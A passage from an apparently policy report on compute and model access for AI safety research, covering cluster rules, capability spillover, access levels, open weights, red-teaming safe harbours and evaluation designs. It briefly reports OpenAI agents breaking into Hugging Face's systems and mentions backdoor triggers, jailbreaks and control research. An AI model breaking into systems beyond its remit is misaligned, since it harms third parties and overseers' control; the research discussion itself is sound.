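The funded projects range from pure theory to repeated training runs. The table gives rough figures for some of them. The last three rows use Khandelwal and colleagues' timings and assume a team trains six models for each experiment, three with a safety measure and three without.

| Type of work | What the compute does | Rough amount (A100-hours) |
|---|---|---|
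| Economic theory of AI incentives | Little or nothing | Close to 0 |
| Comparing people with and without AI tools | Runs a finished model for the participants | Small, mostly model credits |
| Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing | Adapts an existing model once | About 160 |
| Six pre-training runs, one billion parameters | Trains small models from scratch | About 10,000 |
| Six pre-training runs, 6.9 billion parameters | Trains medium-sized models from scratch | About 89,000 |
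| Six runs at each of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion | Shows how the effect changes with size | About 139,000 |

In the theory project, which comes from the Alignment Project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. More GPUs would make little difference to this work.

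The last row matters because researchers want to know how safety measures will work on models larger than any they can train. One Schmidt-funded project studies how the effects of pre-training interventions change with scale. An experiment of that kind with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters would occupy the entire CAIS cluster for about three weeks. Even the largest of these is far smaller than a frontier model, so the team would have to assume that the trend continues.

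CAIS's scheduling rules make that kind of experiment harder. Jobs that need many GPUs get lower priority, and a job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff approve more. A team can save its progress and rejoin the queue, but might have to do so dozens of times to finish one long run. The rules make sense for a cluster with 350 users, since a single large training run could otherwise shut out everyone else, but they also favour work on existing models.

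Most published safety research is of that kind. In the conference count, 73 percent of the 2,328 safety papers were about interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) or red-teaming (286), which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Researchers can do much of this work on small open-weight models. Only nine papers were about control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and five were about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it.

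Extra compute alone may not fill those gaps. Training a small model to deceive people costs no more than the fine-tuning done by Gade and colleagues, so a lack of GPUs probably doesn't explain why there are only five papers. The topics are new, and the count leaves out reports and blog posts, where much of the work on them appears. Targeted programmes can also reinforce the existing pattern. CAIS says it is particularly keen to support adversarial robustness and transparency in language models, which are already among the topics with the most papers. A programme that aimed for a wider range of safety topics would have to choose projects partly by how neglected they were.

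### Does safety compute speed up capabilities?

The main objection to these schemes is that safety research can make AI more powerful as well as safer. For example, researchers interested in safety developed training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This made models easier to direct but also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. If compute for safety leads to more methods like this, it could bring forward the dangers that its funders want to reduce.

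One Alignment Project grant shows the difficulty of separating safety research from work that improves models generally. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which they hope to use to steer training towards safer results. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". If it does, a company could adopt the change to train models more cheaply and ignore the safety results.

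*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues from CAIS, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. Most language model benchmarks, including many meant to measure safety, correlated strongly with general capability and with the compute used in training. Suppose a developer releases five models, each larger than the last, and their scores on a test of ethical judgement rise from 50 to 90 percent, in step with their scores in mathematics and reading. If a safety team raises the ethics score by making its model better at reading the questions, it has made an improvement that would have come with the next, larger model anyway.

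This weakens any claim that an access programme has made AI safer because its users improved a safety score. But if larger models make fewer medical mistakes, patients who rely on them are safer, even though nobody set out to do safety research. And on some safety measures, more capable models should do worse. CAIS built one such measure from 3,668 multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. More capable models generally know more of the answers, so lowering a model's score without harming its other abilities takes deliberate work.

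Funders have since become more demanding about tests. Schmidt Sciences complains in its description of the field that many safety tests are highly correlated or easy to train for. In its 2026 call, it said it was unlikely to fund a new benchmark without a credible argument that the benchmark measures what it is meant to and would still do so once developers tried to raise their scores on it. This makes it harder to win compute for a test that only tracks general ability, although reviewers still have to judge the argument before anyone has done the work.

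Supporters of compute for safety research reply that a funder can direct it to work that does little for capabilities. CAIS has the strictest rule, excluding projects that improve general capabilities and those that improve safety only because they improve general capabilities. It defines general capabilities to include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. A general cluster like NAIRR's has no such rule. Anyone who uses the CAIS cluster for unapproved work can lose access, temporarily or permanently.

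The amount of compute is also too small to affect the race between companies directly. One H100 does the work of about 2.4 A100s in Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, so the CAIS cluster equals roughly 107 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI has more than 16,000 times as much compute. If safety compute speeds up capabilities, it does so through ideas that companies use at their own scale.

A rule about a project's purpose can't fully control how others use its results. For instance, Casper and colleagues' defence usually kept ordinary performance higher than standard adversarial training did. That is good for safety, because companies are more likely to use a defence that doesn't make their product worse, but it also makes the product easier to sell. CAIS's reviewers could reasonably approve such a project without knowing how it would turn out.

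Applied very strictly, the rule would also exclude some useful work. Alignment training is the second-largest group in the conference count, and a method that makes a model follow its users' intentions more reliably will nearly always make it more useful too. A funder that rejected all such projects would leave them to the companies and could support only attacks, tests, monitoring and interpretability, which do less to strengthen models but don't by themselves make them behave better. CAIS and the UK institute seem to draw the line in different places. Silverstein and Ganguli's project won a British grant because it promised predictability, but CAIS might have turned it down because it could also improve performance.

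## Access to models as well as machines

A safety team with the whole CAIS cluster to itself could train small models, attack them and study their internals. It could not do the same to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies keep those models' weights (the parameters that training produces) on their own machines. Research on those models therefore requires the companies' permission as well as compute.

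### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, the activations (numbers the model calculates as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how the output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the source code and the company's own test results.

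The table applies these terms to the forms of access that researchers usually meet.

| Form of access | What the researcher can do | Safety work it allows | What extra compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Ask questions by hand | Looking for harmful answers | Nothing |
| Model credits | Ask questions automatically, by the thousand | Measuring how often a model misbehaves | More questions |
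| Fine-tuning on the company's machines | Retrain the model on chosen examples | Testing whether safeguards survive retraining | More retraining runs |
| Internals through a service | Read and change activations without copying the weights | Interpretability; attacks guided by gradients | Little, since the host runs the model |
| Downloaded weights | All of the above, and keep an altered copy | All of the above, with no company able to end it | A great deal, since the researcher runs the model |

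For some work, credits are enough. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000. Someone typing by hand would probably never see it, but credits for 30,000 conversations would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Credits help much less if a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase, a million conversations without that phrase won't reveal the problem. Black-box testers also can't tell whether a chatbot declined a harmful request because the model refused or because a filter blocked its answer. The difference would matter if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

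*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice, work on models of any design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when testers need more than black-box access.

Casper and colleagues are right about which methods each level allows, since nobody can run a gradient-based attack without gradients. But they reviewed testing methods and did not measure how many more problems testers find with deeper access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from deeper access. Research on open models can also substitute for access to closed ones, as when Zou and colleagues' attack on open models also worked on GPT-4.

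Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, added information and time to the list of what testers need. Stephen Casper is an author of this paper too, so it is not an independent second opinion. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run tests it has already written, but has little time to design new ones for the model or repeat those that gave odd results.

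They propose three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous abilities:

- AL1: black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, for a large jump in ability
- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step-change in ability or when the decision to release depends on the tests

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The three levels are an attempt to define it.

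### What open-weight models changed

Open weights let researchers run tests without asking a company's permission each time, and they also save compute. A group with four A100s can download a model with 6.9 billion parameters in an afternoon. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that pre-training one would take the same group about 170 days.

The best attempt to measure the effect of releasing a model is Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), which studies LLaMA, a language model that Meta made available to researchers on 24 February 2023. Habibi used activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website, as a proxy for research activity. He compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on large language models with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. In a difference-in-differences analysis of 21 weeks around the release, the language model researchers' activity rose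 by 40 to 140 percent relative to the others, depending on the method and the period. It fell in the first week, perhaps because people were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks.

The upper end of that range is probably too high. Habibi calculated each person's change as a percentage of their own earlier activity, so going from one contribution a week to three counts as much as going from 50 to 150. In raw counts, the rise was about 0.8 contributions a week per researcher. Another estimate from the counts, 1.133, appears to be a ratio, which would mean a rise of only 13 percent.

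The cause is also uncertain. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and language model researchers were already becoming more active than the comparison group. Habibi allowed for earlier trends and still found an increase when he ended his analysis the day before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. But we can't tell from contributors to non-AI projects what language model researchers would have done without LLaMA in such a busy year for their field. Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA, and acknowledges that this makes causal claims difficult. The study is reasonable evidence that an open release can stimulate work on language models, but it measures code and doesn't separate safety research from other work.

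*Position* (2025), which argues that the law should make frontier companies release small versions of their models, bears more directly on safety. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives to develop red-teaming, defences against attacks or interpretability tools, and reports that several of the results later carried over to companies' closed models. It calls LLaMA's release a natural experiment but offers no comparison group. Some of the teams would presumably have used another open model if LLaMA had not been released.

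#### Which models researchers use

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models as tools or objects of study between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026, while the share using an open-weight family reached 44 percent. Of the papers that used several families, which are more often research on AI itself, 87 percent included at least one open-weight family.

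Meta's Llama no longer leads. Among papers that used several model families, its share fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026, while Qwen, a Chinese family, reached 62.1 percent. Among papers that used only one family, Qwen accounted for half of those with an open model. Open weights have therefore given researchers an alternative to GPT, but many have settled on the same one, as they did with BERT.

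Use of open models also varies by country. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that about 52 percent of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used an open-weight model in 2026, compared with about 28 percent of those with no visible link to China. Anyone can download the same files, so availability doesn't explain the gap. Cost, language and habit may all contribute. For a researcher without GPUs, paying a few dollars to use a company's model can be easier than finding a machine to run a free one.

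#### What weights leave out

Most open-weight releases give white-box access to the finished model, but developers often withhold the training data and code. For its Pythia models, however, the non-profit research group EleutherAI published the training data and copies of each model saved at 154 points during training.

A student with one GPU can test the saved copies in order and see when an ability appears, without the large amount of compute needed for pre-training. The student still can't change what the model was trained on, so an experiment like the one on violent training text would need new training runs.

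The models that matter most for safety are the least likely to be open. Habibi examined 86 models and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25 percent. For every ten points by which a new model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release the weights. His explanation is commercial, since a company with a large lead can charge for access. Companies also have a safety reason to withhold weights. Removing Llama 2's safeguards cost Gade and colleagues very little, and a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

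### Sharing one large model

Open weights are of little use to someone who can't run the model. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Loading it takes at least eleven H100s, while a typical academic can use about four GPUs.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the Northeastern University project that appears among NAIRR's examples, runs such models for everyone. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it works:

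1. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, using free software called NNsight. The code names the places in the model to read or change.
2. NNsight turns the code into a compact description of those operations, called an intervention graph, and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the operations inside a copy of the model that is already loaded, alongside other people's experiments.
4. The researcher gets back only the values the code asked to save.

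In one of their examples, setting three internal units of a smaller Llama model to a high value makes the model answer "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment needs a few lines of code, and the researcher never handles the weights.

On an ordinary cluster, each group would reserve its own machines and load its own copy of the model. Thirty groups studying the largest Llama would need at least 330 H100s, most of which would sit idle while people read their results and planned the next test. On NDIF, they could share one copy on 11 H100s, with short waits when several ran experiments at once. A shared service could support much more of this kind of work with the same compute than separate allocations could, but it does not help a group that wants to pre-train its own model.

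Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked at which models interpretability researchers study, using 184 papers from an earlier review of the field. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, although much better open models existed. The team suggests this is partly because large models are difficult to run.

That is plausible, but they were building a service to solve the problem, so they had an interest in finding it. Papers also take months to write, so many of those published in 2023 must have begun before LLaMA came out. Some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, or because earlier papers used them. A better test would be whether people who join NDIF move on to larger models. The 2024 paper compares the service's speed with other ways of running large models, but doesn't test this.

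NDIF hosts open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study closed ones. But its design matches what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run almost any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. A company could give outsiders the same kind of access to its closed models. David Bau of Northeastern is an author of both the NDIF paper and the Casper paper.

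### Permission to test

Even black-box testing can break a company's rules, because usage policies generally forbid attempts to draw harmful material out of a model, which is what safety testers do. A tester with generous credits could therefore lose them for running safety tests. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that some researchers feared lawsuits.

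Longpre and colleagues describe effects on what gets studied and who studies it. Researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or test text instead of images, to stay out of trouble. Companies run programmes that give approved researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. Applicants without such a contact might never get a reply.

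These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They show that some people who do this work have faced the problem, but not how many studies it has prevented. Plenty of critical research has appeared anyway, including several of the authors' papers on ways to get around chatbots' safeguards.

They proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Since a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they suggested that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for testers, or that companies create a transparent appeals process for suspensions.

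In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, published a standard promise to protect people who test AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). Organisations that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if somebody else sues over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, so its value depends on whether the largest AI developers adopt it.

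Legislators have paid less attention to the problem. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on frontier AI and found that none protects security researchers who use AI in their work. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. That would give those developers good reason to block any request that looks like an attack, and researchers' requests often do.

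### Why companies set limits

Companies restrict access partly for safety. A tester who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and that knowledge could leak. Testers often want a version that doesn't refuse requests, to see the worst the model can do, and a dishonest tester could use it to plan a real cyberattack. Companies also have commercial reasons. Outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and testers who visit several companies may carry ideas between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

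Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of what each visitor opened, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. That seems right for a handful of vetted testers, but these methods would be much harder to apply to hundreds of university groups, so the precautions that make deep access safe also limit how many researchers can get it.

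Companies have given the most access to a few chosen organisations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later found two new security flaws in it, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI presents this as an example of cooperation making its products more secure, but it chooses which examples to publish.

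#### Testers inside the companies

In 2026, companies began to give outside testers internal access. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to them in public. Other testers get less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish.

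In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, these organisations can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with the compute they need, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

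OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics thought the company's new AI safety programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the testers could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

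Six organisations appear in these agreements, counting Faculty, an Accenture-owned business that is working with Anthropic. METR is on both companies' lists. The companies chose all six. This is deeper access than any university group with a national allocation can get, and it may lead to safety findings that nobody else could produce, but it does little to make the participants more diverse.

Deep access also has to last long enough to be useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work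 they found less reliable than a human researcher's. More compute would have let them run more agents, but would not have given them more time to check the results.

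## What would have happened without the access

An access programme can count the papers its users write with its GPU-hours or model credits, but that count can be larger or smaller than the programme's effect. A team that wins 10,000 free GPU-hours might otherwise have run the same experiment on its university's cluster and published a few months later. Panels also choose strong applicants, so comparing winners with everyone else exaggerates the award's effect.

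Giving researchers compute can displace other research and other sources of compute. Researchers who start a new project usually put aside another one, which may have been just as useful. A university whose staff can use a national cluster for free may put off replacing its own GPUs, and a company may stop giving credits to groups that now have public compute. But people outside the programme may also use its results. For example, a team that publishes a good test for deception in models saves other teams from building one.

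### The sum, with invented numbers

These effects fit into one formula:

Net effect = S − A − D + P

S is the supported output that the programme reports, and A is the part of S that would have appeared anyway. D is displaced work, research that did not happen because the people or compute it needed went to the programme. P is spillover, the extra work by people outside the programme. Selection bias has no separate term because it is an error in estimating A.

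The table applies the formula to a programme that reports 100 safety papers. The other numbers are invented. The middle column assumes applicants had few other sources of compute, and the right column assumes they had many.

| Safety papers | If compute was scarce | If compute was easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the programme (S) | 100 | 100 |
| Would have appeared anyway (A) | −30 | −70 |
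| Dropped by the same teams to make time (D) | −10 | −25 |
| Lost because universities and companies cut their own provision (D) | 0 | −10 |
| Written by outsiders who built on the results (P) | +20 | +5 |
| Net effect | 80 | 0 |

Suppose the programme cost £4 million, and the same money spent on research assistants would have produced 40 extra safety papers. The funder chose well if the middle column is right, because the programme produced 80 extra papers, but should have hired the assistants if the right-hand column is right, because it produced none. Both columns are consistent with the same annual report. Half of the 80-paper gap between them comes from A, so A is the number most worth measuring.

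The table includes only safety papers. If the teams in the middle column had also dropped 50 papers on medical imaging, safety research would still have gained 80 papers, but AI research as a whole would have gained only 30. Whether the range of topics widened would depend on how unusual the lost work was.

The formula also leaves out speed. In the survey of laboratories that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster, 30 percent said it had sped up a project they could have done anyway, so their papers belong in A. But a team that finds a flaw before a company releases a model does more good than one that finds it six months later, so a programme should record delays as well as papers that never appeared.

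### What happens to people who are turned down

The best-known estimate of A for research grants comes from medicine. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied every application for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of 7 percent. This implies that a similar researcher without the grant would have published about 14 papers in that time. Comparing applicants with nearly equal scores on either side of the funding line gave a similar result.

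Jacob and Lefgren think that researchers who didn't get a grant often found other funding, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The study counted only the applicants' own publications, so it would have missed papers that their students and staff wrote without them. Applicants near the funding line may also gain less from a grant than the strongest applicants do.

Grants can increase the total amount of research even when winners and rejected applicants go on to publish about the same amount. If a biologist who is refused a government grant wins a charity's grant instead, someone else misses out on the charity's money. Comparing the two biologists then shows almost no effect, although the government's money has paid for one more project in the country as a whole. With compute, a rejected team takes nothing from others if it uses GPUs that would have stood idle, but it makes other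 users wait longer if it joins the queue for a full university cluster.

Rejection can also do more lasting damage. Williams's *Study*, a news report in The Scientist, describes research on applicants for an early-career grant. Those who scored just below the funding line won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less. Much of that gap may be money that went to one group of researchers instead of another, so the finding shows that an award can change a career, but not that it adds to research overall.

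Estimates of the effect of research grants vary widely between countries and subjects. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of Russian medical grants on the number of papers or citations. The largest gain in the earlier comparisons of winners and losers that it reviewed was about six extra papers in physics over four years. None of the evidence it reviewed came from a randomised study.

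Winners' opinions of their grants tend to be more favourable than their publication records. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) describes an evaluation of about 2,600 Danish research grants. More than nine in ten researchers said the grant had let them produce very novel results. When the evaluators compared winners with rejected applicants, they found limited evidence of any effect on publications or citations, though winners were 7 percentage points more likely to become professors. The evaluators could not tell how much other support the rejected applicants had received, so they may have underestimated the effect. Even so, these findings are a reason to discount claims like the US National Science Foundation's that NAIRR made possible work that would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible".

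#### A programme whose losers often gave up

Next Generation Services, a British programme, gave £20.3 million in grants between 2018 and 2022, mainly to help law, accounting and insurance firms adopt AI. *ISCF Next Generation Services Evaluation* (Glass, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the companies the programme had turned down. Fifty-three percent had not carried on with their projects, and 25 percent had found other public or private funding.

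Companies that did not win grants still increased their spending on AI and data research, from £86,000 to £183,000, while winners increased theirs from £99,000 to £628,000. A difference-in-differences calculation gives an effect of £432,000 per company. The grants may also have drawn in private money instead of replacing it, since winners invested an average of £546,000 more in their projects after the grants ended.

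The panel had judged the rejected projects weaker, and some companies may have dropped theirs because the idea didn't work. Only 48 unsuccessful applicants answered the final survey, down from 80 in the first. If all 48 answered the question about their projects, the true share that gave up could plausibly be between 39 and 67 percent, and the companies that didn't reply add further uncertainty. The average for winners' later investment is based on 22 answers.

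If supported companies would otherwise have behaved like rejected ones, about 47 of every 100 supported projects would have gone ahead anyway, probably on a smaller scale. That is closer to the middle column of the invented example than to the right-hand column.

### Which case compute resembles

Jacob and Lefgren measured whether people kept publishing, while Glass and colleagues measured whether a particular project went ahead. A researcher who is refused compute may well publish as much as before but drop the project that needed it.

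In its effect on the number of papers, compute looks more like the American medical grants. The NAIRR pilot provided computing resources but no money for the research itself, and it expected applicants to have funding already, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its users therefore had salaries and usually a team, and would have written something with or without the GPU-hours. They could also turn to an open-weight model or one of the many other programmes that now exist.

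In its effect on which projects teams choose, compute looks more like Next Generation Services. Most academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cloud budget, so a team whose pre-training experiment needs 100,000 GPU-hours can't easily switch to another supplier. It will probably study a model that has already been trained instead. A count of papers would show no effect, even though the team had abandoned its original question.

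A also depends on the size of the award. At the price Khandelwal and colleagues quoted for reserving A100s, the 10,000 GPU-hours of a British Gateway award would cost about $19,000, and the 150,000 hours of the largest Innovator award about $280,000. The British chips are newer, so they would cost more. A professor with a grant might find $19,000 for a project that mattered, but few could find $280,000. Small awards to funded researchers therefore probably have a large A, while large awards, and small ones to people with no grants, probably have a smaller one.

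Programmes that aim at safety face a further trade-off. Myers (2020) studied targeted funding at the National Institutes of Health and found that it took a substantial sum to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic. If AI researchers are similar, an offer of compute for safety will mostly attract people who already work on safety. This will displace little work in other fields, but much of what they do with the compute would have happened anyway. A programme that attracts newcomers will have a smaller A, but it will displace more work in other fields.

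### Studies that could measure the effect

UKRI, the British research funder, commissioned the review by Frontier Economics to learn how to evaluate its own programmes better. The reviewers read 30 studies in full and found only one randomised trial of a research or innovation programme. Most of the others compared the people or firms a funder chose with similar ones it did not.

#### Drawing lots

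The randomised trial tested a British scheme that offered small companies vouchers worth up to £5,000 for expert advice. More than 6,600 applied, and the funder awarded about 3,100 vouchers by lottery among those that met a minimum standard. Winners became more likely to get outside funding for innovation and to set up new ways of managing it, but the researchers found no lasting effect on patents or trademarks.

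A third of the winners never used their vouchers. The main analysis still counted them as winners, because the companies that did use their vouchers were different from the start. For example, they were smaller and more likely to have chosen a supplier before applying. A compute programme should also count teams that win GPU-hours and never log in as winners. Leaving them out would mean comparing keen researchers with everyone else, which the draw was meant to prevent.

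Critics object that allocating support by lottery is wasteful, because results depend heavily on who receives it. Frontier Economics cites this argument from a study of business support programmes, which also warned that trials need every winner to get roughly the same support. Compute suits a lottery better than business advice does, because one GPU-hour on a given machine is the same as another. A panel can also fund the outstanding proposals, reject the poor ones and draw lots only among those it can't choose between. The trial then measures the effect on that middle group, which would gain or lose support if the programme's budget changed.

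Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose AI researchers publish an average of three papers in two years, with a standard deviation of three. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of one extra paper, a trial would need about 140 winners and 140 losers. To detect an effect of half a paper, it would need about 560 of each. If the compute doubled the share of researchers who published a safety paper, from 10 to 20 percent, 200 in each group would be enough. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded 60 projects from a shortlist of 101, which is too few for such a trial, but several programmes could pool their draws.

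#### Scores and budgets

A funder that won't choose applicants by lottery can instead compare those just above and below a cut-off score, a method called regression discontinuity. The Italian region of Emilia-Romagna gave research grants to firms that scored at least 75 out of 100. Using a sample of 612 firms, economists compared those on either side of the cut-off and found that the grants led to more patents, especially at small firms.

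The method works only if the funder sticks to the line and nobody gives near-misses special treatment. If a programme sends its best rejected applicants to another cluster, they no longer show what happens without access. The result also applies only to applicants near the line, so it can help a government decide whether to fund a few more projects, but not whether to close the whole programme.

Sometimes a limited budget creates a comparison group by accident. Smart, a British grant scheme for small firms, ran out of money before it had funded every application that passed the quality threshold. Evaluators compared 293 funded firms with 189 unfunded ones, most of which had either passed the threshold or fallen just short of it. They left out the highest-scoring winners, about 7 percent of firms, because no unfunded firm resembled them.

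NAIRR had a similar opportunity in its first round. Reviewers approved 50 projects, but the pilot had enough resources for only 35, Sethuraman Panchanathan, then director of the National Science Foundation, told FedScoop (*NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). That was also the round that asked for work on safe and trustworthy AI. The 15 teams left out are too few for a firm conclusion about the number of papers, and some may have been given computing time later, but someone could still ask them what they did in the meantime.

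A programme that reduces every award to fit its supply of compute can also repeat the XSEDE comparison, which measures how extra compute affects people who already have some.

#### Waiting lists and invitations

The British government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 and build a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Parallel Parliament. New capacity will arrive in stages, so some researchers will get it before others. But scientists can log in from anywhere in the country, so those near Edinburgh will get no special access, unlike those near university computers in the 1950s. To compare teams with and without access, the programme would have to approve a group of teams and choose at random which half starts in January and which in July.

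The UK government's guidance on evaluating AI tools in public services suggests randomising the timing of access in this way. This is easier to defend than a lottery because everyone eventually gets the compute. Half of foundation model projects take about four months or less, so a six-month wait would be long enough to show some results, but too short for large pre-training projects. Teams that knew their start date might also postpone work until then, which would make the compute look more useful than it was.

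When teams get access at different times, a simple difference-in-differences calculation can use early teams as the comparison group for late ones. If the early teams are still improving because of the compute, the late teams' gain looks too small. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group only with teams that are still waiting or never get access.

The same guidance describes a design for programmes with spare capacity, which the AI Research Resource had at first. Anyone may apply, but the programme picks some departments at random and offers them training and help with the application. If those departments later publish more safety papers than the others, the access probably caused the difference, unless the training alone did. Of these designs, this one comes closest to answering the question that interests advocates of broader access, because it includes people who would otherwise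 never have applied.

#### Asking those who lost

Following up with rejected applicants is the cheapest option and the easiest to start. It can't fully remove selection bias, but it can show directly where people went for compute and what they gave up. Frontier Economics warns that a funder may need permission to collect data from unsuccessful applicants, so the application form should ask for it.

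Unsuccessful applicants have little reason to answer surveys. In the voucher trial, 356 companies without a voucher replied, compared with 1,107 with one. A compute programme can look up unsuccessful applicants' papers instead, and survey them only about things that publication records don't show, such as whose GPUs they used.

#### Records and measures

The table lists what each design would need. In every case, the programme should collect all of an applicant's papers, not just those that acknowledge the programme, because otherwise it will miss displaced work.

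| Design | Records to keep | Measure of safety | Measure of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Everyone in the draw, the result, and hours used | Safety papers per entrant, winners against losers | Spread of topics in equal-sized samples of each group's papers |
| Score cut-off | Every score, the line, and any exceptions | Whether the chance of a safety paper jumps at the line | Whether topics new to the researcher become more common at the line |
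| Formula cuts | Amount recommended and amount awarded | Safety papers against the share received | Popularity of topics against the share received |
| Staggered starts | Approval dates and actual start dates | Safety papers, and new safety projects, while some teams wait | Whether waiting teams fall back on the same few open-weight models |
| Random invitations | Departments invited and not invited, and who applied | Safety papers per department | Departments publishing their first AI paper |
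| Follow-up of rejected applicants | Proposal, existing hardware, and consent to contact | Share of proposed safety projects that went ahead | How far the finished work moved from the proposal |

People who classify the papers should not know who won the lottery, so the acknowledgments should be removed. They should judge each paper's purpose from its methods and results, not its abstract. Comparing winners and losers can't show whether the programme made participants more diverse by attracting people from universities that had never done AI research, because both groups come from the same pool of applicants. Randomly choosing whom to invite to apply can show this.

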